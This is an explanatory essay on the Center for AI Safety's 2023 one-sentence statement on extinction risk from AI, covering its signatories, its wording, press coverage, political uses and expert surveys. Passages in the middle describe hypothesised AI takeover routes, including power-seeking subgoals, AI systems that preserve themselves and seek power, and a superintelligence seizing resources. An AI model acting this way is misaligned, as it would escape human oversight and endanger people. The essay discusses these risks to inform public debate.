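# The Center for AI Safety's 2023 one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI

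## What the statement says, how it was made and who signed it

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit organisation in San Francisco, published the *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. The statement is a single 22-word sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." More than 350 people had signed it by the day of release, including Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers who did most to develop the neural networks that current AI runs on, also signed.

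Extinction risk is the chance that humanity dies out entirely. A war or epidemic that killed half the world's population would be an unprecedented catastrophe, but it would not count as extinction because people would survive. The statement uses "extinction" for the risk from AI and lists pandemics and nuclear war alongside it as "societal-scale risks", a broader term that also covers disasters many people would survive.

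### The setting in spring 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, in March 2023, less than four months after its chatbot ChatGPT brought such models to the general public. A week later the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit that works on risks from AI, published an open letter, usually known as the pause letter. It asked every AI lab to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also asked for independent audits before training, tracking of large pools of computing power, and public funding of safety research. The dangers it listed ranged from machine-made propaganda and job automation to a loss of human control over AI.

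More than 1,000 technologists and researchers, including Elon Musk, signed the pause letter in March, and the total later passed 30,000, but the leading labs went on training. Few of the signatories came from those labs, as Roose noted in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023), the New York Times article on the statement's release. Altman complained that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023). Bill Gates didn't sign it either, because he doubted that a pause by one group would solve anything.

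Talk of extinction from AI could still draw laughter in the spring of 2023. When a reporter asked at a White House press conference whether it was crazy to worry that "literally everyone on Earth will die" because of AI, the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, could not keep a straight face. *Facing AI extinction* (Krueger, 2023), a comment piece that New Scientist published on 20 April, begins with that scene. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher then at the University of Cambridge, answered that the worry was not crazy and asked why more experts were not speaking up.

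Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk more freely about the harms AI might do. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei met President Biden and Vice President Harris that month to discuss regulation. On 16 May, Altman told a Senate hearing on AI, "I think if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong." The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023), a story on the statement published two weeks later, pictured him at the hearing. In the week before the statement came out, Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed an international body for AI modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which works to control the use of nuclear weapons. The heads of the largest labs were therefore already asking for regulation in public, though most had not signed the one prominent letter on the subject.

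### How the statement came about

The single sentence was Krueger's idea. He proposed it instead of another long letter, hoping that more people could agree to it. In later testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, he said he had "initiated" the statement and described the professional climate that had made it seem necessary. He had come to the field after 2012 already worried that AI might cause human extinction, and hoped that the experts would have good reasons not to be. Instead, he found that hardly anyone was thinking about the question. For most of his career, he said, it was "a taboo topic", and researchers feared for their jobs if they raised it.

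Krueger also outlined for the committee how extinction might happen, which the statement does not do. In Krueger's account, AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, but developers can instil goals in their systems only approximately. A superintelligence with goals slightly different from the intended ones might take the resources that people need to survive and use them for its own purposes. Other signatories may have had quite different dangers in mind.

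CAIS turned the proposal into a public campaign under its executive director, Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher. Its stated mission is to reduce societal-scale risks from AI through research, advocacy and "field-building" (bringing more people into work on AI safety). According to Roose, the organisers first showed the statement to a few prominent experts, including Hinton. It then reached several of the major labs, where some employees signed it. Hendrycks called the result a "coming-out" for people in the industry who had previously voiced their concerns only in private. *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, a report by the Australian broadcaster ABC, describes a more active role for CAIS, saying it had convinced major figures in the industry to go public. Hendrycks told ABC by email that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

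Open letters on the internet attract false signatures, and a fake signature from Hinton or Altman would have discredited this one. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) confirmed each signatory by email or through personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Anyone could submit a name through a form on the page, which then sent a verification email. Because of the checks, some new signatories in the first days had to wait for their names to appear.

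The press release went further than the one-sentence statement, which was all that the signatories had endorsed. Its headline put the "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", a claim about the size of the danger, whereas the statement only ranks priorities. The release also cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said AI threatens humanity's future, and quoted Hendrycks on the need for conversations like those nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb.

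### The preamble and its two aims

CAIS placed a four-sentence preamble above the statement. At 78 words, it is more than three times as long as the statement itself. It says that experts, journalists, policymakers and the public increasingly discuss a broad range of "important and urgent risks from AI", but that voicing concern about the most severe of them can be difficult. According to the preamble, the statement is meant to overcome that difficulty and open up discussion, and to create "common knowledge" of the growing number of experts and public figures who take the most severe risks seriously.

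In its technical sense, common knowledge is a state in which everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. A related term, the Overton window, means the range of opinions that people can voice in public without losing standing. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement that Hendrycks posted on the discussion forum LessWrong, the stated hope was to bring extinction risk from AI "further into the overton window".

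Suppose ten researchers on the same corridor each worry about extinction from AI but expect the other nine to laugh at the idea. All ten keep quiet, which reinforces that expectation. If a friend then tells each of them in confidence that the others are worried too, all ten know it, but each may still think the others haven't heard and may still expect a joke at the next seminar. A public list with all ten names removes that doubt, because everyone who reads it knows the others can read it too. Raising the subject now carries very little risk, so the opinion has moved inside the Overton window even though nobody has changed their mind.

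Both aims assume that a good deal of unspoken worry already existed. Hendrycks told Roose it was a misconception that there were only "a handful of doomers", and said many people would admit to such concerns in private. Krueger's account of a taboo also suggests this. Both men had a stake in the project, so their word is weaker evidence than a survey taken beforehand would have been. Hundreds of people signed quickly, which gives them some support. But a signature doesn't show whether the person had kept quiet until then, and a few of the best-known signatories plainly had not, including Hinton, who had been giving interviews for a month.

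### Who signed

Roose described the first 350 or so signatories as executives, researchers and engineers working in AI. Such people, including more than 100 professors of AI, formed the core of the list, but his description omits the specialists in other dangers whom CAIS had also recruited. The table names some signatories from each group, with the posts they held or had held when they signed.

| Group | Some of the signatories |
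|---|---|
| AI companies | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Kevin Scott (Microsoft), Mustafa Suleyman (Inflection AI) |
| AI researchers at universities | Geoffrey Hinton (Toronto), Yoshua Bengio (Montreal), Stuart Russell and Dawn Song (Berkeley) |
| Chinese institutions | Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan (Tsinghua University), Yi Zeng (Chinese Academy of Sciences) |
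| Nuclear risk | Allison Macfarlane (former head of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission), Angela Kane (former UN disarmament chief) |
| Pandemics and infectious disease | Stephen Luby (Stanford), Leonid Chindelevitch (Imperial College London) |
| Climate | Alan Robock (Rutgers), Bill McKibben (Middlebury) |
| Philosophy | David Chalmers, Daniel Dennett, Peter Singer |
| Politics | Ted Lieu (US congressman), Kersti Kaljulaid (former president of Estonia) |

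In its press release, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) emphasized the standing of the AI researchers who signed. It pointed out that Hinton and Bengio were the two most cited computer scientists, and that the signatories included people who wrote the standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning (the training of systems by reward). David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, signed, as did Ilya Sutskever, who had worked on every version of GPT. CAIS counted three winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, one of whom, Martin Hellman, is a cryptographer. The count is now too low, because Joseph Sifakis, who won in 2007, is also on the list, and Andrew Barto, another signatory, received the award in 2025.

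Most of the signatories who specialize in nuclear, climate and pandemic risk have no particular knowledge of AI, so their signatures are weak evidence about how likely it is to cause extinction. But they know from experience what a global priority looks like, and they were willing to see AI placed beside the dangers they had spent their careers on. The few signatories from Chinese institutions made it harder to treat the concern as an American or British one. They included academics as well as Hongwei Qin of SenseTime and Hongyi Zhang of ByteDance, both Chinese technology companies.

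Bengio and Russell signed both the statement and the earlier pause letter. Altman and Gates had not signed the letter but did sign the statement, presumably because it didn't ask anyone to stop anything. Their signatures and those of the other company heads drew most of the statement's press coverage and most of the suspicion about it.

### Who did not sign

The largest gap among the signatories was Meta's leadership. After listing companies whose executives had signed, the Center for AI Safety noted in its press release that "leaders from Meta have not". Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research, did not sign, though Hinton and Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him for their work on neural networks, did. The press often calls the three the godfathers of the field. Some Meta employees did sign, including Felix Juefei Xu, a research scientist at Meta AI, and Angie French, a director of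 marketing science, who are both listed on the Center's *Statement on AI Risk* page.

Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist whose online courses introduced many people to machine learning, is also missing from the list. More surprisingly, so is Musk, who had been the most famous signatory of the pause letter. Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, two co-founders of his company xAI, did sign. CAIS did not explain in its release why Meta's leaders were absent, and Roose reported only that LeCun had not signed by the Tuesday the statement appeared. Those missing from the list may have refused to sign or may never have been asked.

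### The page in 2026

CAIS still hosts the statement, but has renamed the page *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* and given it its own web address. The earlier title, "Statement on AI Risk", left out "extinction", the word that had made the statement news. The new title is close to "AI Extinction Statement", the name CAIS used in its press release on the first day. The statement's wording is unchanged, and the preamble still appears above it. The page also has a section of press coverage and a "Take action" link to other things a reader might do.

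The list grew after the launch from about 350 names to more than 600. Some affiliations must date from July 2023 or later, because they are with xAI, which Musk did not announce until then. CAIS has otherwise tended to leave job titles as they were. It still lists Sutskever as chief scientist of OpenAI, Mira Murati as its chief technology officer and Suleyman as chief executive of Inflection AI, though all three left those posts in 2024. Dennett, who died that year, appears as an emeritus professor at Tufts University.

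## Why it was one sentence, and whether that made it too vague

Hendrycks told reporters why the statement was so short on the day it came out. Experts who worry about powerful AI often disagree about which dangers matter most and how to prevent them, but he told Roose that a short text could unite them. The organisers didn't want to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", he said, because that "dilutes the message". He told Fortune that a longer text can bury its main point and that "people might object to small details". He hoped others would later think about policies.

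Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose a letter makes five claims, 80 percent of experts agree with each one, and agreeing with one claim makes an expert no more likely to agree with another. Then only about 33 percent of the experts (0.8 to the power of five) agree with the whole letter. With thirty claims, about one in 800 do. In practice, experts who agree with one claim are more likely to agree with others, so the group that agrees with everything shrinks less, but adding a claim can never enlarge it.

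A later campaign lost potential signatories this way. A LessWrong user called Ishual and some fellow campaigners sent AI safety researchers a short statement supporting a ban on superintelligence, and several people who wanted such a ban still declined to sign. The campaigners' post, *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, goes through the objections. Some researchers found a term ambiguous, some wanted their own main concern added, and others wanted a mechanism for lifting the ban. Any change would have meant going back to everyone who had already signed. One reader replied that the campaigners should first have asked prominent researchers what they would sign, and thought, but wasn't certain, that CAIS had worked out its sentence that way.

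### The sentence phrase by phrase

The first half of the statement is "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". To mitigate a risk is to make it smaller, by any amount and by any method. "The risk" implies that the chance of extinction is above zero, but the sentence gives no probability, date or cause. Someone who puts the chance at one percent over the next century can sign it, as can someone who expects extinction within ten years. Krueger is near the pessimistic end of this range. In *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, Krueger (2026) wrote that AI would surpass human intelligence in roughly five years without a change of course, and that an outcome in which humanity loses all power and dies out "could be more likely than not".

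The words "from AI" are also open to interpretation. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, an essay published the same day as the statement, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) took them to imply an autonomous system that turns on people. They thought people misusing AI, through malice or carelessness, would become dangerous much sooner. But the wording covers misuse too. If someone used AI to design a pathogen that killed everyone, most people would call that extinction from AI.

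There can be many global priorities, and the sentence doesn't rank AI among them. Lazar and colleagues reserved the term for the most important and urgent problems humanity faces, and they were not convinced that extinction from AI was one of them. Krueger has since used stronger words than "a global priority". He wrote in his 2026 essay that reducing extinction risk "ought to be an overriding priority", and he told the Canadian committee that the issue should be every nation's "number one foreign policy priority". Signatories who had spent their careers on climate change or nuclear weapons would have had trouble endorsing either phrase.

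The second half places AI risk "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". "Alongside" can mean that the dangers are equally large, equally urgent, or only in the same category. CAIS leaned towards equality in its publicity. Its press release with the headline about nuclear war quoted Hendrycks calling for "the same level of effort" that the world had put into reducing nuclear risk. The LessWrong campaigners went further and summarized the statement as putting AI "at least on par with the threat of a nuclear war", though neither this phrase nor Hendrycks's was in the text that people signed.

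Climate change is missing from the comparison, though climate scientists signed. Readers who discussed the announcement online suggested several reasons, none of which came from CAIS:

- Climate change is gradual and bound up with everyday life, whereas a few actors could cause a nuclear war or release an engineered pathogen, which makes those dangers closer to AI.
- In the United States, the comparison would have drawn attacks from the left for belittling climate change and from the right for making AI risk look equally political.
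- Many people would refuse to put AI on a par with the climate, so mentioning it would have cost signatures.

The reader who raised the question thought climate change was the only major risk that the world was handling well. If pandemics and nuclear war get too little attention, giving AI the same amount is a modest goal. McKibben, the environmentalist, did not object to the wording. When Fortune asked whether he might be drawing attention away from the climate, he said he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it would act in time on one of these challenges.

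### A weak reading and a strong reading

On a weak reading, the statement means that AI could cause extinction, that the chance is too high to ignore, and that governments should work to reduce it, as they do with pandemics and nuclear war. A signatory who means this agrees that the subject deserves public money and official attention, but can still build AI, expect the danger to be decades away, and oppose any particular law.

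On a strong reading, the statement means that extinction from AI is about as pressing as nuclear war and that the world should treat it as one of its most urgent problems. Lazar and two colleagues argued that if signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, company heads ought to close their data centres at once and hand their work over to governments. Researchers ought to give up on making today's systems safe and demand an end to them. But Lazar and his colleagues doubted that most signatories believed this. They thought most signatories expected runaway AI only after a major scientific advance that nobody could predict, in which case more immediate harms deserved more weight.

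That argument omits a position between the two readings. A distant danger can still be urgent if preparing for it takes a long time. Hendrycks made this point in the press release, noting that pandemics were "not on the public's radar" before COVID-19 and arguing that it was not too early to set up institutions for AI. A company head may also think that shutting down alone would only leave AI development to less careful rivals. Krueger now accepts something close to the strong conclusion and wants an international ban on developing more powerful AI. Signing the statement he initiated in 2023 did not require agreeing with that, and the heads of the labs would presumably have refused to sign if it had.

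### Bruce Schneier's second thoughts

Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, signed the statement and regretted it within days. The headlines about extinction surprised him. "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction," he wrote in a blog post of 1 June 2023, *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*. He thought AI was comparable to pandemics and nuclear war, "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over", and had taken the statement to mean the same.

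He also wrote that he had signed because the statement seemed to him like a short version of a point he had made in a talk the month before. In that talk he had argued that humanity's power was outgrowing its systems of government, and had named AI, synthetic biology and nuclear weapons among the dangerous technologies. He was happy to put pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI "in the same bucket", and thought that spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics was "a really low bar". He wrote that he clearly should have focused on the word "extinction" rather than the comparisons.

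Schneier did worry about catastrophe from AI and robots, because they act directly on the physical world and are vulnerable to what he calls class breaks, in which one flaw lets an attacker into every system of the same kind. But he agreed with Lazar and colleagues that more urgent harms deserved more weight, and he ended the post by telling himself to stop signing group statements.

Vagueness was only part of the problem, because "extinction" is the most exact word in the sentence. Schneier read the statement as describing something milder because it compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war, which most people would expect humanity to survive. Nobody knows how many other signatories read it as he did, and one case is not enough to estimate from. His mistake is still awkward for a project meant to create common knowledge, since anyone who saw his name on the list would have wrongly concluded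 that he took extinction seriously.

### The missing path to extinction

The statement also doesn't explain how AI would cause extinction. The German broadcaster DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that it named no specific risks, no degree of severity, no remedy and nobody responsible for finding one. Ng, the Stanford computer scientist who did not sign, titled his reply *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* and asked for a conversation about realistic risks. His request is reasonable. People know roughly how a nuclear war would start and how it would kill, which helps them judge the danger and choose precautions, but they can't do either for AI without an account of how it would cause extinction.

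CAIS described such mechanisms elsewhere. Shortly before the release, it published a discussion of Bengio's ideas about how an AI system might come to pursue goals that clash with human interests. DW summarized four routes:

- A malicious person gives the system a harmful goal.
- Developers specify a harmless goal badly, and the system draws the wrong conclusion.
- The system adopts subgoals that help it reach its target at too great a cost to people.
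- Competition between AI systems favours selfish behaviour, as it does among animals.

*Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023) quotes an email to CBS in which Hendrycks wrote of "numerous pathways to societal-scale risks from AI" and listed the use of AI to make bioweapons as one of them.

A week after the release, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) used its newsletter to explain how competition could make AI dangerous, drawing on a paper by Hendrycks. The biologist Richard Lewontin had proposed that natural selection operates wherever individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and the fitter ones spread more. CAIS argued that AI development meets all three conditions. For example, social media companies tried different recommendation algorithms and built on the ones that held users' attention, so the algorithms became more addictive.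 CAIS said the same pressure would favour AI systems that replace workers, preserve themselves and seek power, even if this harmed humanity.

So the organisers had mechanisms in mind, but the signatories had not endorsed any of them. Some of these mechanisms would first lead to people losing power or to a very deadly attack, and it takes a separate argument to show that extinction would follow. One reader of the announcement suggested asking the signatories to rate the probability of each risk, which would have been more informative than a list of names. Including one mechanism in the sentence would have driven some signatories away, because a person who fears engineered pathogens may find selfish machines far-fetched.

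### Four statements compared

Three other public statements help test the trade-off between detail and support: the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, and *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by employees of AI companies.

| Text | What its signatories ask for | Signatures | Heads of the leading labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter (March 2023) | A halt of at least six months to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | More than 1,000 in March, later more than 30,000 | Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign |
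| The statement (May 2023) | No specific action, only that extinction risk from AI be a global priority | About 350 at launch, later more than 600 | Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed |
| Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | A ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers will do it safely and keep control, and the public strongly supports it | More than 65,000 | None among the names at the top of its front page |
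| *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) | US support for an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development | 1,386 | Amodei signed; Altman and Hassabis are not among the 20 names at the top of its list |

The organisers counted different people, so the totals don't necessarily contradict Hendrycks, even though the text that asked for least has the fewest signatures. The Future of Life Institute invited the general public to sign. Its Statement on Superintelligence had 32,214 signatures in an early count by Zvi, a writer on AI who had signed it, in the blog post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), later put the number above 50,000, and the most recent of the three sources is the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. For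 its own statement, CAIS published only the names of people it considered prominent enough. Only employees of AI companies could sign *Pacing the Frontier*, and many did so anonymously. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted on GitHub on the first day, also titled *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 267 anonymous signatories out of 1,134.

The last column of the table shows that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the one text that asked for no action. Length cannot explain this, because the central demand of the Statement on Superintelligence takes 30 words and that of *Pacing the Frontier* takes 27, though both have introductions. The texts differ much more in what agreeing would mean for the labs. The pause letter would have stopped their own training runs, and the superintelligence ban would rule out something that several of them openly want to build. *Pacing the Frontier* asks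 the US government to help prepare for a slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, noted that the text does not ask any company to slow down now and that its language is "slightly vague".

The four texts suggest that a burdensome demand drives away company heads more than ordinary supporters, though four are too few to prove a rule and AI changed a great deal between 2023 and 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* reported a poll in which 64 percent of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Some experts also sign texts they would have worded differently. Zvi gives the example of Nate Soares, a researcher who signed the Statement on Superintelligence.

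A specific demand can also be used against people who never supported it. Zvi declined to sign the pause letter, which he found "deeply flawed", but was glad at first that it existed. He later called that a mistake. He thought the letter weakened the impact of the CAIS statement, and that critics used the letter for years against anyone who warned about advanced AI, as if all of them had wanted a pause.

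*Pacing the Frontier* addresses part of the problem by letting signatories attach comments to the shared text. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who also signed the 2023 statement, wrote that *Pacing the Frontier* "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Sutskever, who also signed both, wrote that the effort had to be international and that "a bad implementation can make things worse". Schneier could have used such a comment in 2023 to make clear that he had a catastrophe short of extinction in mind.

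### The dispute between Dean Ball and Scott Alexander

The Statement on Superintelligence also started an argument about whether people should call for something without saying how to do it. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on AI at the White House earlier in 2025, called the statement counterproductive and silly, according to Zvi. Ball argued that any concrete version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". Stopping everyone from building superintelligence would require worldwide coordination, and he expected this to create a global body with unchecked power, which he considered worse than no ban. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed and described the text as a "Stop AI" letter, though it concerns only superintelligence.

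Scott Alexander, a blogger who often writes about AI, defended vague declarations of intent. He argued that people first need to establish common knowledge that they care about a problem, and can then work out specific plans. He also questioned Ball's assumption about the form a ban would take, and asked why even that version would be worse than doing nothing. He compared the statement to calls for the abolition of slavery.

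Ball accepted that analogy up to a point. He replied that he would have stayed silent if the statement had simply said "we shouldn't do this ever", but he couldn't see how existing research could continue under the "until proven safe" condition. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, because he assumed that the authors had added the condition to win over people like Ball. Ishual's campaigners had heard the opposite complaint from researchers who wanted a way to lift the ban. Hendrycks had described this difficulty in 2023, that a clause that reassures one reader can put off another.

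Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, offered child labour as another precedent. He argued that people rightly demanded a ban on it before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement, and that he and Tegmark disagreed about the nature of intelligence and superintelligence. Ball preferred practical, incremental work.

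Ball's objection hardly applies to the 2023 statement, which contains no ban and no condition for lifting one. Alexander's defence fits the statement better, since CAIS wanted to create common knowledge and Hendrycks hoped that policies would follow. But that defence depends on somebody writing the policies later, and the 2023 signatories had not promised to support any.

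## How the sentence has been used since 2023

Newspapers and broadcasters were the first to use the sentence, and several reported its claim about priority as a claim about the size of the danger. How much priority a danger deserves depends on how likely it is, how many people it would kill and how much anyone can do about it. A government could therefore give equal priority to preventing a likely war that most people would survive and an unlikely disaster that would kill everyone.

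### The headlines

The Center for AI Safety blurred the difference before any reporter did. Its press release title put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", and the text described the signatories as "establishing" extinction from AI as one of the world's most important problems. The Washington Post used "on par with nukes" in its headline, and the story also ran in The Spokesman-Review as *AI poses ‘risk of extinction’ on par with nukes, tech leaders say* (2023). A Fortune article, *Sam Altman and other technologists warn* (Bove, 2023), used "on par with pandemics and nuclear warfare".

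The New York Times and the BBC left the comparison with nuclear war out of their headlines. Roose's headline in the Times used only the phrase "risk of extinction", but his first sentence put AI "on a par with pandemics and nuclear wars". The BBC's headline, *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn*, is fair to the statement, because calling for a risk to be mitigated implies that the risk exists. But later in the article, the BBC wrote that the statement "compares the risk to that posed by nuclear war".

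"On par" could still mean equally important, but another news story, *AI poses risk of extinction, tech leaders warn in open letter*, said that AI might be as likely to wipe out humanity as nuclear war or a pandemic like COVID-19. The signatories had not compared probabilities. The comparison is also odd, since such a pandemic has almost no chance of killing everyone.

Reporters may have taken the idea from the press release CAIS issued the same day. Hendrycks also encouraged it by telling the Post that AI risk was "underemphasized relative to the actual level of threat". Tim Wu, a former White House adviser on technology, had told the paper a week earlier that the harms of AI were not "yet shown to be like nuclear technology". His objection applies more to the headlines than to the sentence, which can be true even if AI and nuclear weapons have little in common. The headlines surprised some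 people, including Schneier, who had signed the statement.

### Replies from London and Washington

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, reposted the statement on Twitter and added, "The government is looking very carefully at this," according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. He told reporters that people would be concerned by reports of "existential risks, like pandemics or nuclear wars" and that he wanted them to be reassured. He also stressed the benefits of AI, such as new antibiotics. The Campaign for AI Safety, a group that wanted to halt large-scale AI research, counted the reply as a victory for Krueger and CAIS. It urged its supporters to "go all the way to a moratorium," which Sunak had not promised.

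At a White House briefing on 31 May 2023, a reporter asked whether the National Security Council took seriously a warning that AI "could lead to human extinction". John Kirby, the council's spokesman, answered that AI held both promise and peril and mentioned a recent meeting with company heads. "So, yes, we're taking this extremely seriously," he said, according to the transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023). He didn't use the word "extinction". When Jean-Pierre was asked about the statement, she replied that to seize AI's opportunities, "we must first mitigate its risks".

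Jean-Pierre had laughed at a similar question earlier that spring. CAIS had hoped for more serious answers like these, but two of them are weak evidence that the Overton window had moved. A spokesperson would find it hard to laugh at a warning signed by company heads whom the president had just met, whatever the government thought of it.

### Two speeches in the autumn of 2023

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read the whole sentence to the European Parliament in her State of the Union address on 13 September 2023. She had just told members not to underestimate the "very real threats" from AI, and she described the signatories as "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts". She then called for quick adoption of the AI Act, the EU's law on AI, and for a global panel on the technology's risks and benefits, similar to the one that reviews climate science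 for governments.

None of her proposals dealt specifically with extinction. The AI Act grew out of a promise she had made before taking office, so the quotation lent urgency to existing plans. In the same part of the speech, she announced that European supercomputers would open to AI start-ups. The statement's wording does not rule out speeding up AI development, so a politician can quote it while doing so.

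Sunak quoted the statement in full in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023) on 26 October 2023, a week before he hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. He introduced it after describing the loss of human control over AI as one of "the most unlikely but extreme cases". He said that this was not something to be "losing sleep over right now" and that some experts thought it would never happen. But he argued that the consequences would be very serious if it did, and that leaders had a responsibility to act when so many of the biggest developers were warning of the risk.

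Sunak's argument shows why the company heads' signatures mattered to governments. He announced a national AI Safety Institute to test new systems and pointed to £100 million already invested in a government taskforce, but said that the UK would "not rush to regulate". The 22-word sentence doesn't specify a policy, so someone who wanted a ban on further development could have quoted it too.

The press split over Rishi Sunak's speech much as it had over the statement in May. LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* (2023) kept the claim about priority. The Independent's *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) presented Sunak as warning about the scale of the risk, although he had called the danger unlikely.

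### The International AI Safety Report

In the same speech, Sunak proposed an international panel of experts to report on the state of AI science. The project that followed, chaired by Bengio, produced an interim report and then a full one in January 2025. Both quote the statement only as far as "a global priority", leaving out the mention of pandemics and nuclear war. The cut removes the words that had misled headline writers, but it also leaves readers unable to tell what kind of priority the signatories had in mind.

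In the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the experts quoted the sentence to show that leading researchers had emphasised loss of control, but noted that the signatories did so "without explicitly referring to loss of control" and that expert opinion "cannot replace research". In the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the experts dropped the caveat about the wording and described loss of control as "among the concerns" that led people to sign.

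That is true of some signatories, including Krueger, whose account of extinction depends on it. But it goes beyond the statement, which covers deliberate misuse equally well. The later report is still cautious about the danger itself, saying that loss of control would not necessarily be catastrophic and that researchers had described the routes to catastrophe only "in broad strokes".

### The sentence as proof that experts agree

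Advocates and researchers have used the sentence mostly to show that experts worry about extinction. One signatory wrote on LessWrong that their talks to charities, business leaders and government officials almost always included a slide with the full text and selected names. In this use, the names matter at least as much as the text. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the race to build AI that matches human abilities, has the sentence as its epigraph. The epigraph lists five of the more than 600 signatories: Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Hinton and Bill Gates.

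Some writers treat the signatures as settling whether AI poses an extinction risk. *Taking control*, a policy paper from October 2023, opens its case by stating that advanced AI "poses an extinction risk to humanity", and describes the signatories as "acknowledging" it. That word presents their opinion as fact, because people can only acknowledge what is true. The paper then proposes that the most advanced AI research take place in a secure international facility, a proposal the signatories had not endorsed.

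*Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) includes the sentence in a table of "assessments of the level of risk", next to the philosopher Toby Ord's rough probabilities for various causes of extinction. The sentence doesn't belong there, because it doesn't state a level of risk. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a safer way of building AI, separates the severity of an event from its likelihood more carefully. It cites the statement only for the view that losing control of AI could be as severe as extinction, and notes that opinions on the probability vary.

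The most ambitious proposal to draw on the statement came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if companies build it with anything like today's methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of superintelligence. The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, fewer than developers used for several models already on the market. It would also track AI chips and restrict research.

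To justify such measures, Scher and colleagues wrote of a "broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human interests) is a significant threat. They first cited the "hundreds of luminaries" who signed the statement. But the sentence doesn't mention misalignment, and a few hundred names can't establish what the many thousands of people in the field think. Scher and colleagues then cited Bengio's personal estimate of a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and a survey of researchers. The survey is a better test of consensus.

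Although the sentence has been widely quoted, there are few documented slogans, memes or parodies based on its wording. It is long for a placard and contains no demand that a crowd could chant. The phrases that spread most widely were "risk of extinction" and "on par with", which headline writers used.

### What surveys of AI researchers found

CAIS published the names of people who signed, but not the number who saw the sentence and declined, so nobody can work out what share of experts supported it. A survey starts from a defined group and records the answers of people who disagree, though researchers can ignore it too, and those who answer may be unusually interested in the subject.

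In the 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cited, Katja Grace and her colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Among those asked about the long-run effects of AI that can outperform humans at all tasks, 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance that the outcome would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* cites an earlier survey of 738 experts, in which the median answer to a similar question was 5 percent.

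These figures support part of the claim to consensus. Most respondents in 2023 put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10 percent, so they did not share the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's alarm. Many could still have signed the statement, because a 5 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and few people would leave a danger of that size off a list of global priorities.

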